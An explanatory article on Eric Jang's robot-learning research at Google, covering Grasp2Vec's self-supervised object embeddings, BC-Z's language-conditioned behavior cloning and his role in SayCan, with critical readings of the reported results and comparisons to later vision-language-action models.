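# Eric Jang's robot learning research at Google Brain: Grasp2Vec, BC-Z and SayCan

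## What were these papers trying to solve, and what was Jang's part in them?

In robot learning, a machine learns its behavior from data instead of following movements that an engineer programmed. A long-standing difficulty is generalization, which means succeeding in cases that were not in the training data. A robot trained with certain objects, rooms and commands often fails when one of them changes. Eric Jang, then a researcher at Google, co-wrote three papers on this problem: Grasp2Vec (2018), BC-Z (2021) and SayCan (2022).

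When Jang began, getting a robot to pick the right object out of five was a research problem. These papers' results are now part of the field's history. In September, Jang (2026) observed in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* that the general-purpose language models millions of people use for other things were starting to do robot tasks "quite competently". Two months later, OpenAI moved its robotics researchers onto other teams, which Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, connected with the same development.

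### Four kinds of generalization

Before the three papers, Jang (2017) distinguished two kinds of generalization in *Expressivity, Trainability, and Generalization in Machine Learning*. In "weak" generalization, the test cases differ slightly from the training data (a cloudy day, a worn object, a noisy camera), and in "strong" generalization they differ a lot. For supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers, he rated the weak kind as "getting there" and the strong kind as hard. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, he rated both as "mega-hard". Training itself was also fragile at the time. When he added one dimension to a robot control task, his algorithm's performance fell from above 80% to 10%.

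For a household robot, it is more useful to ask what has changed. The object may be new, as when a robot that has practiced on other mugs faces one with an odd handle. The scene may be new, as when a robot that can open the doors in one house moves to another. The task may be new if the robot has learned to wipe a table and pick up a tray, but nobody has shown it how to wipe the tray. Or a robot that can find a sponge, pick it up and carry it may get a new instruction, such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?"

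New tasks and new instructions both present the robot with a sentence it has not met before. The robot has no demonstration of the behavior a new task requires. If only the instruction is new, it already knows every movement it needs, but must work out which ones the person wants and in what order.

*Grasp2Vec* (Jang, Devin and colleagues, 2018) deals with new objects, which a robot learns to recognize by picking them up. In *BC-Z* (2022), which they presented at a conference in 2021, Jang, Irpan and colleagues trained a robot on 100 tasks and tested it on new ones. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SayCan, deals with new instructions, many of them long or vague, in an office kitchen.

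None of the three papers focuses on new scenes, but two include tests in them. BC-Z has a side experiment with meeting-room doors that were not in the training data, and Ahn and colleagues ran SayCan both in a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, and in the real kitchen that it imitated. The phrase "new task" is also a slight overstatement, because most of BC-Z's held-out tasks (tasks for which the robot had no demonstrations in training) pair objects that the robot had handled separately. They usually require a new combination of objects rather than a new kind of movement.

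### How a robot learns from data

In all of this work, the robot learns a policy, which is a function that turns camera images and a goal or command into robot movements. The policy is a neural network that runs repeatedly during a task. BC-Z's policy takes in a new image and outputs a movement ten times a second.

The network needs the goal in numerical form, so it is given an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image, an object or a sentence. Similar things get similar numbers. BC-Z represents each command as a list of 512 numbers. If the tasks were simply numbered from 1 to 100, the policy would have no basis for carrying out task 101. An embedding gives it at least a chance of acting sensibly on a command that was not in its training data, because the new command's numbers will be close to those of similar commands that were.

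Training also requires a signal about what went right. People can provide it by labeling images, but that is slow, so Google's roboticists relied on self-supervised learning, in which the labels come from the data itself. A robot arm closes its gripper, lifts, and checks whether it is holding something, and the result serves as the label. In a blog post about *Grasp2Vec*, Jang and Devin (2018) compared this with how people learn: "we know what actions we took, and we learn from the outcome."

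Reinforcement learning uses such outcomes to improve the robot's behavior. The robot tries things, receives a reward when it succeeds, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Many versions, including the ones discussed here, learn a value function, which estimates future reward. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the value is an estimate of the chance of success, and SayCan relies on this interpretation. For example, a movement toward the middle of a mug might have a value of 0.9, and a movement toward the gap between two mugs might have a value of 0.1.

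In behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a person steers the robot through a task many times and the policy learns to copy the person's actions. This requires no reward and no trial and error, but small copying errors accumulate. If each decision carried a 1% chance of a mistake from which the robot could not recover, a robot that made 100 decisions in an episode would finish about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). BC-Z's robot makes well over 100 decisions per episode.

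That arithmetic is too optimistic because it treats the slips as independent. A slightly wrong movement leaves the arm in a position the human demonstrator never visited, so the camera image is unlike the policy's training data. The policy's next movement is then more likely to be wrong, and the arm drifts further. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. One standard remedy is an algorithm named DAgger, in which an expert labels the correct action in situations the learner gets into. Jang and colleagues write in the BC-Z paper that this is awkward with robot arms, because the person has to annotate the right movement while not controlling the robot. They let the person take over the controls instead.

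### Google's robot arms before Grasp2Vec

Google's program started with teaching robots to pick up any object. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) ran between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time for two months and collected over 800,000 grasp attempts. They used these to train a network to predict, from camera images alone, whether a given gripper movement would result in a successful grasp. Google's *Deep Learning for Robots* (2016) describes the advantage of using many arms. A child needs about a year to learn to grasp objects reliably, but networked robots can share their experience instantly.

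The high point of this line of work was *QT-Opt*, a reinforcement learning system from June 2018, with Jang as the sixth of eleven authors. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) collected 580,000 grasps on seven arms over four months, using about 1,000 different objects. Staff swapped the objects every four hours during business hours, and the arms ran unattended at night and on weekends. A hand-written routine that succeeded 15 to 30% of the time began the collection, and the learned policy took over once it succeeded 50% of the time. The reward was 1 if the gripper ended the episode holding an object above a certain height and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for each step. To check whether a grasp had succeeded, the arm dropped the object back and software compared images from before and after the drop.

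At the center of QT-Opt is a value function $Q(s,a)$, the expected reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Training pushes each estimate toward a target, which in simplified form is

$$r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards. Training with this formula gives a high value to the moment just before a successful lift, then to the moment before that, until the network can value a movement made many steps before the gripper closes. QT-Opt differs in this way from the 2016 system, which predicted only whether the next grasp would work.

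The value function determines the policy, which is to take the action with the highest $Q$. The program can't try every action because a gripper can move in infinitely many ways. Instead, it samples 64 candidate movements, keeps the best 6, fits a bell curve to them, samples 64 more from that curve, and repeats the selection. Without being programmed with any grasping strategies, the robot learned to knock over a ketchup bottle to make it easier to pick up, and to let go of a slipping object and grip it again.

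QT-Opt succeeded in 96% of attempts to grasp objects absent from its training data, with seven robots making 102 attempts each. The 2016 method reached 78%. This is strong evidence of generalization to new objects only, since the arms, bins and camera positions stayed the same. The robots also returned every object to the bin, so easy targets never ran out. When Kalashnikov and colleagues had a robot empty a bin of 28 test objects without putting any back, its success rate over 30 attempts was 76%, and it cleared the bin in two of five trials. The last objects were usually very small and often stuck in a corner.

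QT-Opt's larger limitation for household use is that it does indiscriminate grasping. Picking up any object earns the same reward, so the system has no way to use a request for a particular one, such as a stapler.

Jang's own first paper on grasping had gone after this problem a year earlier. Jang, Vijayanarasimhan and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-End Learning of Semantic Grasping*, wanted a robot to pick up an object of a requested class, from a list of 16 such as erasers, combs, spoons and soda cans. They split the decision into two estimates and multiplied them:

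$$p(\text{grasp} \mid \text{image}, \text{action}) \times p(\text{class} \mid \text{image}, \text{action}, \text{grasp})$$

One network estimates whether a movement will pick up any object at all. Another estimates what class of object will be in the gripper if the grasp works. The robot looks for a movement that makes the product of the two estimates high.

The grasp network could learn from the outcomes of the robots' own grasps, about two million of them. The class network needed another source of labels, because a gripper can detect that it is holding something but not that the thing is a comb. The team had the arm lift each object to the camera for a close-up, and paid online workers to label 20,000 of these pictures. They trained a classifier on those labels and used it to label 300,000 more. For another 10,000 examples, they filled each robot's bin with objects of a single class, so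 the label was obvious.

In the test, each bin held five objects from different classes. The grasp network alone, which did not take class into account, picked up something in 73% of attempts on unfamiliar objects and the right class in 13%, about the rate expected by chance. The best version trained without pictures of the test objects got the right class in 35% of attempts, and adding close-ups of those objects to the training data raised this to 39%. Both versions did much better than chance but still failed in most attempts.

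A classifier that the team built for a comparison system shows part of the reason. It was right 95% of the time on new close-ups of objects from the training set, but 35% of the time on close-ups of new objects from the same 16 classes. Training on hundreds of objects had not taught it to recognize staplers in general.

Each labeling task cost only about two cents, but Jang and colleagues objected in Grasp2Vec that depending on labels stops a robot from improving by itself. It can go on grasping for months, but the experience nobody has annotated does not directly improve its ability to recognize things. They kept the close-up but no longer had people label it. They also changed the goal from grasping a class of object to instance grasping, which means picking up the particular object asked for.

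### Who did what

Grasp2Vec has four authors. Jang and Coline Devin, then a Berkeley doctoral student interning at Google Brain, marked themselves as equal contributors; the others are Vincent Vanhoucke and Sergey Levine. BC-Z has eight authors, with Jang and Alex Irpan listed first as equal contributors. It is reasonable to call these two papers Jang's work, as long as Devin and Irpan get equal credit. The wider research program was not Jang's alone either, since Levine is an author of every robotics paper described above, from the 2016 grasping study to SayCan.

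Jang had a much smaller part in SayCan. SayCan lists its 45 authors alphabetically and describes their contributions in an appendix. According to the appendix, Jang built the behavior cloning policies, oversaw the training data, wrote parts of the paper and helped steer the team and its research. He is not among the five people listed as having designed or implemented SayCan (Karol Hausman, Brian Ichter, Levine, Alexander Toshev and Fei Xia), and Ichter initiated and led the algorithm. So Jang helped build the robot's ability to pick things up, which drew on BC-Z, while others devised the way a language model chooses among the robot's skills.

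On his website, Jang says he co-led the team of more than 20 people that produced SayCan. The SayCan paper's appendix lists Hausman and Kanishka Rao as co-leads of the project. Both can be true, since leading a team is different from leading a project, but neither means that he devised the SayCan algorithm.

Jang worked at Google from 2016 to 2022. His group changed its name from Google Brain robotics to Robotics at Google (Jang 2019, *Lessons from AI Research Projects*) and is now part of Google DeepMind. In 2022 he joined Halodi Robotics, which became 1X Technologies and makes a humanoid robot for the home, and was its Vice President of AI. He announced his departure in January 2026 and planned to spend a few months studying before choosing what to do next (Jang 2026, *leaving 1x*).

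## Can a robot learn to recognize objects by picking them up?

When a robot lifts an object out of a bin, everything else stays in the bin. Grasp2Vec uses this fact as a source of labels. Jang and colleagues trained networks so that the embedding of the bin before a grasp, minus the embedding of the bin after it, is close to the embedding of the object in the gripper.

### Subtracting one picture from another

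For each successful grasp, the robot stores three images: the bin before the grasp ($s_{pre}$), the bin after it ($s_{post}$), and the object held up to the camera ($o$). Two encoders, which are networks that turn an image into an embedding, process them. The scene encoder $\phi_s$ takes both pictures of the bin, and the object encoder $\phi_o$ takes the close-up. The training aims for

$$\phi_s(s_{pre}) - \phi_s(s_{post}) = \phi_o(o)$$

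Suppose that embeddings have only three numbers, and that a bin holds a cup (2, 0, 1), a brush (0, 3, 1) and a block (1, 0, 2). The embedding of the bin is their sum, (3, 3, 4). The robot removes the brush, which leaves (3, 0, 3). Subtracting this from the original sum gives (0, 3, 1), the embedding of the brush. Real embeddings are much longer, nobody decides what each number stands for, and the result of the subtraction matches the object's embedding only approximately.

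The equation alone has a useless solution. If both encoders output zeros for every image, the subtraction always works and the embeddings contain nothing. Jang and colleagues avoided this with the n-pairs loss, which compares each grasp with the other grasps in the same training batch. Let $a_i$ be the before-minus-after difference for grasp $i$, and $p_i$ the embedding of the object from that grasp. For a batch of $B$ grasps, the loss is

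$$\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[-\log\frac{e^{a_i^\top p_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{a_i^\top p_j}}+\lambda\left(\lVert a_i\rVert^2+\lVert p_i\rVert^2\right)\right]$$

The product $a_i^\top p_i$ is large when the difference and the object's embedding match. The fraction compares this product with the products for every object in the batch. It is close to 1, and its negative logarithm close to 0, only if the right object matches much better than the others. The term with $\lambda$ penalizes large embeddings, because otherwise the networks could lower the loss by scaling them all up. Training applies the loss both from differences to objects and from objects to differences.

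In the invented example, the difference (0, 3, 1) has a dot product of 10 with the brush, 1 with the cup and 2 with the block. The fraction is $e^{10}/(e^{10}+e^{1}+e^{2})$, or about 0.9995. If all the embeddings were zero, the fraction would be one third and the loss much higher.

The encoders also replace any negative feature with zero, so an object can only add to a scene's embedding. If negative numbers were allowed, a bowl with the embedding (−2, 0, −1) would cancel the cup, and a bin holding both would have the same embedding as an empty one.

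The scene encoder first produces a grid of embeddings, one for each region of the image, and then averages them into a single list. Averaging throws away position, which suits the subtraction, since a cup should count as the same cup wherever it lies. The system can still locate objects because matching an object against the average is the same as averaging the matches at the $N$ positions of the grid:

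$$\phi_o(o)^\top\phi_s(s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\phi_o(o)^\top\phi_{s,\text{spatial}}(s)_{x,y}$$

Training can raise the average match only by raising the match at particular positions, and the positions that change when the brush leaves the bin are mostly those where the brush was. To find an object, the program computes the match at every position without averaging and takes the highest point of the resulting heatmap. When Jang and colleagues tried the same procedure with an untrained network, it failed, which indicates that the ability comes from the training rather than the network's architecture.

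The subtraction rule is least accurate in a messy bin. If the robot lifts a box that was covering a spoon, the spoon appears only in the second picture. The difference is the box minus the spoon. Such errors vary from grasp to grasp, so a large dataset should reduce their effect.

### Rewarding the right grasp

The embeddings can also replace the human labels in instance grasping. The robot receives a goal image of the desired object in a gripper and earns a reward for picking up the same object. Jang and colleagues used the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the desired object and the grasped object as the reward. This is the dot product of the embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. Because the embeddings have no negative features, it ranges from 0 when they have no features in common to 1 when they point in the same direction.

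This reward depends on how well the embeddings distinguish objects. In the invented example, the brush and the cup have a similarity of 0.14, so a robot that was asked for the cup and picked up the brush would get very little reward. But the cup and the block have a similarity of 0.8, so picking up the block instead would earn most of the reward.

A second difficulty is that an untrained robot mostly picks up the wrong object and so gets little reward. Relabeling helps with this. If the goal was the cup and the robot picked up the brush, the program stores the attempt a second time with the picture of the brush as the goal and a reward of 1. This label is correct because those movements are a good response to a request for the brush, and assigning it requires no object recognition. The idea comes from a 2017 method called hindsight experience replay. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory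 Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) explains that the method gives a robot a useful signal from nearly every attempt, even if it rarely reaches its goal.

Jang and colleagues trained this goal-conditioned policy only in simulation, using the QT-Opt algorithm on 1,000 simulated arms in parallel. The objects were scans of mugs, bottles, cups and bowls, 44 for training and 15 for testing. Each bin held up to six objects, with no duplicates. The table gives the percentage of grasps that picked up the requested object over 700 trials.

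| Training signal | Training objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (picks up anything) | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Relabeling only | 50.4 | 41.1 |
| Relabeling, with random other goals counted as failures | 22.1 | 19.0 |
| Relabeling and similarity from an autoencoder | 18.7 | 20.9 |
| Relabeling and Grasp2Vec similarity | 80.1 | 53.9 |
| The same, with random other goals scored by similarity | 78.0 | 58.9 |
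| True object labels | 83.9 | 43.7 |

Relabeling alone more than doubled the success rate on training objects, and the embeddings accounted for the rest of the gain. With embeddings from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct pictures, the robot did no better than grasping at random. Counting random other goals as failures also ruined the policy, probably in part because a randomly drawn picture sometimes shows the same object from another side, which makes the label wrong.

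On training objects, Grasp2Vec came within four percentage points of a policy trained with the true identity of every object. On new objects it was ten points ahead, which is odd because a learned estimate of identity should not work better than the true identity. Chance in the testing is unlikely to explain the gap, given 700 trials, but chance differences between training runs could. Relabeling could also have contributed, since the policy with true labels apparently trained without it. The result is good evidence that the embeddings can replace labels, but only weak evidence that they are better. Both policies also did much worse on new objects, even though these were mugs, bottles, cups and bowls like the ones used in training.

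In another simulated test, Jang and colleagues averaged the embeddings of two goal objects and gave the result to a policy trained on single goals. They counted a grasp of either object as a success. The policy succeeded 51.9% of the time with training objects and 42.9% with new ones. A policy that ignores the goal and picks up any object gets a single requested object 18.3% of the time with training objects and 21.9% with new ones, so it should get one of two about 37% and 44% of the time. By that standard, the averaged goal helped with training objects but not with new ones.

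### What happened on real robots

To train the real-world embeddings, Jang and colleagues used 437,000 successful grasps of roughly 500 varied objects. Six or seven robot arms worked in parallel, each with six objects in its bin, and the team changed the objects about twice a day. They reserved another 42 objects for testing.

The researchers first tested the embeddings without any grasping. In the retrieval test, a program subtracted the "after" embedding from the "before" embedding and found the nearest match in the collection of close-ups. The match showed the right object 89% of the time for training objects and 88% for new ones. In the localization test, the peak of the heatmap fell on the right object 83% of the time for training objects and 81% for new ones. The same type of network trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs labeled by people, scored 18% and 15%, about what guessing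 would achieve with six objects in the bin. Grasp2Vec's training matches an object in the gripper with the same object lying half-buried in a bin, which ImageNet training had not taught the network to do.

The real embeddings' scores dropped much less on new objects than those of the simulated embeddings, which fell from 88% to 64% on retrieval and from 96% to 77% on localization. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the real data having about eleven times as many different objects. That is plausible, but the two datasets differed in other ways. The simulated embeddings came from only 15,000 grasps, and it is harder to tell one unfamiliar mug from another than to tell a bag from a brush. An experiment that varied only the number of objects would show whether their explanation is right.

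Some real-world retrievals failed, and Jang and colleagues suggest that the embeddings separate individual objects less cleanly when there are so many different ones. Several white objects in the simulated test set had similar embeddings, and in one real bin the heatmap highlighted an object of the right color but a similar, wrong shape. Another retrieval failed because the grasp detector had recorded an empty gripper as a success, so the goal image showed no object. The system did find a crumpled bag in heavy clutter, as well as objects that lay in a different position from the one in the goal image.

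The real robot did not use the policy from the simulation. It used the heatmap together with an existing policy for indiscriminate grasping, and both parts, as Jang, Devin and colleagues note on the project's website, learned by self-supervision alone. The program found the peak of the heatmap, converted it into a position in space, and moved the gripper there. The grasping policy then picked up whatever was closest. If the similarity between the held object and the goal image was below 0.7, the robot dropped the object and searched again, for up to 40 time steps. (At that threshold, the invented block would have passed for the cup.)

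This robot picked up the requested object 80.8% of the time for objects used in training and 62.9% for new ones, although Jang and colleagues' blog post gives the second figure as 59%. Both rates are far above the roughly 17% expected from choosing at random among six objects. The drop on new objects is surprising because the heatmap was almost as accurate for them as for familiar ones, and the robot could correct a wrong grasp. The grasping policy may have taken a neighboring object, and the similarity check may have been less reliable for new objects.

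The robot learned to recognize objects by picking them up, within a narrow setting. It could recognize even objects it had never picked up, but always in the same kind of bin, and only from a picture of the object in a gripper. It could not respond to the word "stapler". Jang and colleagues left object classes and other semantic information to future work.

### How robots find a named object now

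Other researchers used similar signals. In *Learning Instance Segmentation by Interaction* (2018), published a few months before Grasp2Vec, a robot tried to grasp what might be an object, and the difference between the images before and after gave the object's outline. *Self-Supervised Unseen Object Instance Segmentation via Long-Term Robot Interaction* (2023) used a robot's interactions to fine-tune an existing segmentation network instead of creating one. Such a network marks the pixels that belong to each object. The fine-tuning raised grasping success, especially in heavy clutter.

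To find an object by name, robots now mostly rely on vision-language models, which are trained on enormous collections of images and text. The Google model in *Gemini Robotics* (2025) can draw a box around an object given its name, category or function. Its successor in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) can point to the objects in a picture that weigh less than ten pounds. Grasp2Vec can't handle either kind of request because it only accepts images as queries.

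In *CLARO* (October 2026), Kim, Bhat and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro list and point to the objects on a cluttered table. SAM 3, a segmentation model, turned the chosen point into an outline, and a separate network worked out how to grip the object. If something was in the way, the robot could push it aside or remove it, then look again. It retrieved the requested object in 88.8% of 80 real trials with 40 objects. The success rate was 97.5% in light clutter and 80% in heavy clutter, though the heavy-clutter figure is uncertain because it comes from only eight scenes. Like Grasp2Vec's real robot, CLARO used one component to find the object and another to grasp it, but no part of CLARO needed training for the robot or the room. Grasping and pushing caused about 80% of the failures, and segmentation about 20%.

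Vision-language models are now also used to judge whether a robot has succeeded. Grasp2Vec's similarity score could indicate only whether two pictures showed the same object. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a model detects when the robot has finished each step of a long task, and it marked a step as finished too early or too late about 4% of the time. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a newer version that processes continuous video and can detect a slip or a spill partway through a task.

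Self-supervised embeddings are still used for that narrower question. A name identifies a category, and a household may have several cups. In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2025) placed a person's own object beside two lookalikes and asked a robot for it. A current model that turns images and commands directly into movements picked the right object 30% of the time, no better than guessing among three. Adding a written description of the object raised this to only 40–45%.

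Lee and colleagues then gave the system about five photographs of the object. A detector found every cup on the table, and a program compared each one with the photographs by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, much as Grasp2Vec compares a held object with a goal image. The program tinted the best match in the robot's camera view and changed "my cup" to, for example, "the red cup". The robot now selected the right object 80% of the time, and its success rate at picking it up and placing it rose from 18.8% to 58.8%. The embeddings came from DINOv2, a network that is self-supervised like Grasp2Vec but learned from unlabeled photographs instead of a robot's grasps.

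Researchers are also still trying to represent a scene as a set of objects. Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, divided DINOv2's output into ten "slots", each of which tends to represent one object, and trained robot policies on them. On four real tasks, the policies succeeded 48% of the time when the slots had been trained on ordinary photographs and 56% when they had been trained on videos of robots. Plain ImageNet features, which had been nearly useless in Grasp2Vec's localization test, did about as well as the best slots on these tasks. The slots were more robust than standard features to changes in lighting and texture, but in heavy clutter a single slot often merged several objects. *STORM* (2026) also uses the instruction to steer the slots toward the objects that matter for the task.

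## Can a robot do a task it was never shown?

The only request Grasp2Vec's robot accepted was a picture of the object to fetch. BC-Z's robot accepted a sentence such as "place grapes in ceramic bowl" and had to identify the objects and what to do with them. BC-Z also used behavior cloning instead of trial and error to train the robot.

In his 2021 essay *Just Ask for Generalization*, Jang explained why he preferred this kind of training. He argued that large amounts of diverse data matter more for generalization than clever model design, so researchers should choose the training method that absorbs such data fastest. Behavior cloning has a known right answer for every example, whereas reinforcement learning has to estimate whether a change to the policy helped, which takes a very large number of attempts when there are many tasks and situations. Jang added that colleagues had found several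 reinforcement learning methods harder to get working on large robot datasets than plain behavior cloning.

### Collecting the demonstrations

Over five months, seven operators recorded 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks on 12 robots, totaling 125 hours of robot time. The operator stood behind the robot and steered its arm by moving a handheld virtual-reality controller. Each table held 6 to 15 household objects. The team assigned tasks at random because operators who chose their own picked whatever was easy in the current scene. A policy trained on self-chosen tasks could infer the task from the image instead of the command.

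People performed 11,108 of the demonstrations from start to finish. In the other 14,769, the current policy attempted the task while a person watched. If the robot was about to fail, the person took control, corrected it and handed control back. This method is called HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger). The team did this in 16 rounds, each with a newly trained policy. The corrections reduce distribution shift because they start from positions that the robot's own mistakes led to.

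To measure the benefit, Jang and colleagues compared two policies trained on equal numbers of demonstrations. The policy trained only on full human demonstrations placed a bottle in a ceramic bowl 27% of the time, while the one that got half its data from supervised runs with takeovers did so 53% of the time. Across eight tasks, their success rates were 23% and 47%.

### From a sentence to a movement

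A sentence encoder, which other researchers had already trained on text, turns the command into an embedding. BC-Z's own training leaves this encoder unchanged. A separate network processes the camera image into many "channels", each a map of where some visual pattern appears. The embedding $z$ then adjusts every channel $F_c$ by a scale and a shift:

$$F'_c=\gamma_c(z)\,F_c+\beta_c(z)$$

If one channel responded to round red things, a command about the red bowl could double its values, and a command about a sponge could multiply them by zero. Real channels rarely have such neat meanings. Three small networks use the scaled channels to predict how far to move the gripper, how to rotate it and how far to close it.

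Jang and colleagues also had to change what the policy copied. The policy makes ten decisions a second, so the arm barely moves between them, and a policy trained on those tiny differences dithered. They therefore set the target several steps ahead. The target for each moment in a demonstration is the first later position at which the gripper's opening or the arm's joints have changed by more than a set amount. The targets are far apart while the arm crosses the table and close together when the gripper opens or closes. Without this change, success on the bottle task fell from 45% to 3%.

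The command could also be a video of a person doing the task. A second encoder learned to turn videos into embeddings, and part of its training pushed each video's embedding toward the embedding of the matching sentence. In an earlier version without this link to language, the embeddings formed two clusters based on which set of objects was on the table, regardless of what the person was doing with them.

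### Why 100 tasks were easier than one

A policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations of the bottle task alone succeeded 5% of the time, while the policy trained on all 100 tasks succeeded 52% of the time. The other tasks included putting a cup, a sponge and a pepper into the same bowl, so the robot could apply much of what it learned from them to the bottle.

The score for the single task was low even though 1,000 demonstrations is a lot. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the variety in the data rather than to a fault in their training method, and results from a simulation support their view. When every simulated object started in the same place, 37 demonstrations were enough for 97% success. With random starting positions, 40 demonstrations gave 56%. The real task varied even more, with different robots, backgrounds and bowls.

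### What the 44% figure includes

The paper's main result is an average success rate of 44% on 24 held-out tasks, which excludes the tasks at which the robot always failed. The text mentions 29 held-out tasks, but the results table has 28, the number also given in Google's announcement, *Can Robots Follow Instructions for New Tasks?* (Finn and Jang, 2022). The percentages below are averages recalculated from the 28 rows. A distractor is an object on the table that the task doesn't involve.

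| Command and scene | Average over all 28 tasks | Tasks with any success | Average over those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence, one distractor | 38.2 | 24 | 44.6 |
| Sentence, four or five distractors | 31.9 | 20 | 44.6 |
| Video, four or five distractors | 4.4 | 9 | 13.7 |

The fairest summary is an average success rate of 38% in a nearly clear scene and 32% in a more crowded one. Jang and colleagues report both figures, but their text pairs the 32% average with the count of 24 successful tasks from the nearly clear scene.

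Some tasks also had very few successes. The table gives a standard error for each rate, which for a success rate $p$ over $n$ trials is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. An error of 15.8 percentage points at 50% success implies ten trials, and most of the one-distractor results are consistent with that number. The robot's 10% success rate at wiping a ceramic bowl with a brush was therefore probably one success in ten. A task with a true success rate of 10% would also produce no successes in ten trials about 35% of the time, and so be left out of the headline average. The averages over all 28 tasks are much more reliable than the individual rates.

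### What was new about the tasks

The training tasks used two separate sets of objects, one for 21 tasks and the other for 79. Four held-out tasks used only objects from the 79-task set. For example, the robot had put a sponge into bowls and cups, and a towel, a brush and an eraser into the tray, but never a sponge into the tray. The other 24 held-out tasks combined objects from both sets. The robot had handled grapes and the ceramic bowl, but never in the same scene. With one distractor object, it averaged 60% success on the first four tasks and 35% on the other 24.

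Six of the 28 tasks were to pick something up, such as the grapes. The robot had never received the command "pick up grapes", but it had picked up grapes every time it practiced putting them in a bowl. Wiping the table with a banana was a more unusual request, and the robot failed at it in every trial with one distractor.

Recombining familiar objects and actions is still useful. Jang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of the four easier tasks, using more than 300 demonstrations of that task, including corrections. These policies all had a 0% success rate. The 100-task policy, which was trained on no demonstrations of those tasks, succeeded between 30% and 87% of the time in the nearly clear scenes.

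### Did the language model do the heavy lifting?

In *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization*, published in December 2021, Jang's explanation for BC-Z's results was that "the language model is doing the heavy lifting of task-level generalization". He thought researchers might be able to "bolt" generalization onto robots using models trained on text.

The comparison with video gives this some support. In crowded scenes, the robot's success rate on held-out tasks was 32% with sentence commands and 4% with video commands. Jang recalled that video commands worked on new tasks only after years of effort and after they were linked to sentence embeddings. But video commands also did worse on training tasks, at 24% against 40%, so part of the gap arises because videos are harder to interpret.

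A better test would replace the sentence encoder with a simple code that has one slot for the verb and others for the objects. "Place", "grapes" and "ceramic bowl" would each have a number, and a new task would be a new combination of familiar numbers. BC-Z's commands were simple enough for this, and every word in the 28 held-out commands also appears in the training commands. Jang described such a code in the same essay and thought it would be enough for a pick-and-place robot, but the BC-Z paper doesn't include the comparison. If the code worked as well as the sentences, the variety of training tasks would explain the robot's success on new tasks, rather than the language model.

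BC-Z's main problem was carrying out commands rather than understanding them. The robot succeeded on 42% of attempts at 21 training tasks when Jang and colleagues gave it a task number, which leaves nothing to interpret, and on 40% when they gave it a sentence. On new tasks it usually moved toward the right objects and then failed in the last centimeter, by not closing the gripper, not letting go or narrowly missing the target. The small gap between training and held-out tasks is less impressive than it looks, because the robot was unreliable even at tasks it had practiced. The two groups also contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much novelty lowered the success rate.

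### RT-1 and the move to web-trained models

Results from Google's next system further challenged Jang's explanation. For *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) used 13 robots to collect about 130,000 demonstrations of more than 700 instructions over 17 months. Their policy used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and took in the last six images instead of one. It succeeded on 97% of attempts at familiar instructions and 76% of attempts at 21 new ones, which were again mostly new combinations of familiar skills and objects.

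Brohan and colleagues also trained BC-Z's network, which SayCan had used for some of its skills, on the same data. It scored 72% on familiar instructions and only 19% on new ones. A larger version scored 56% and 43%. All of these networks received their commands in language, so a pretrained sentence embedding was not enough for good generalization. The comparison also counts against Jang's view that data matters more than model design, because changing the design made a large difference even though the data was the same.

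*RT-2* (2023), to which Alex Irpan also contributed, helped establish the vision-language-action model, an approach that many robot policies now use. Such a model starts as a vision-language model trained on web data and is then trained to output robot movements. In BC-Z, only the sentence encoder had been trained on data from outside the robot dataset, whereas in a vision-language-action model, the part that interprets the camera image has been too. The same year, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled demonstrations from many robots, so a new policy no longer had to start from one laboratory's data.

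### New tasks and new homes in 2026

One of the strongest recent results comes from the company Physical Intelligence. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. The new tasks included pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping headphones. They also tested the model on sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. It followed the instructions more successfully than the company's two previous models did.

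The robot still needed help with longer new tasks. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when just asked to, but it could load the fryer if a person gave it one spoken step at a time, without steering the arm. Ai and colleagues then trained a second policy on records of this coaching to give the steps, and the robot performed about as well without the person.

It is hard to tell how new these tasks were. Anyone can check BC-Z's held-out tasks against its list of 100 training tasks, but the dataset for π0.7 is so large and varied that Ai and colleagues can't say with certainty which tasks are unseen. Related appliances did appear in videos of people and in other groups' robot data.

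Controlled tests in simulation give lower numbers. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, trained several models on the same 70 single-arm tasks. The best was π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence. It succeeded 62.8% of the time on training tasks, 46.7% on new combinations and 26.4% on new categories of object. The scenes contained several possible tasks, so a robot that ignored the instruction could easily complete the wrong one. To measure this, Wilcox and colleagues calculated

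$$L=\frac{S}{S+D}$$

where $S$ is the rate of completing the requested task and $D$ the rate of completing another one. For π0.5, $L$ was 81.5% on new combinations but 44.1% on new categories. With unfamiliar kinds of object, when the robot managed to complete something, it was more often the wrong task than the right one.

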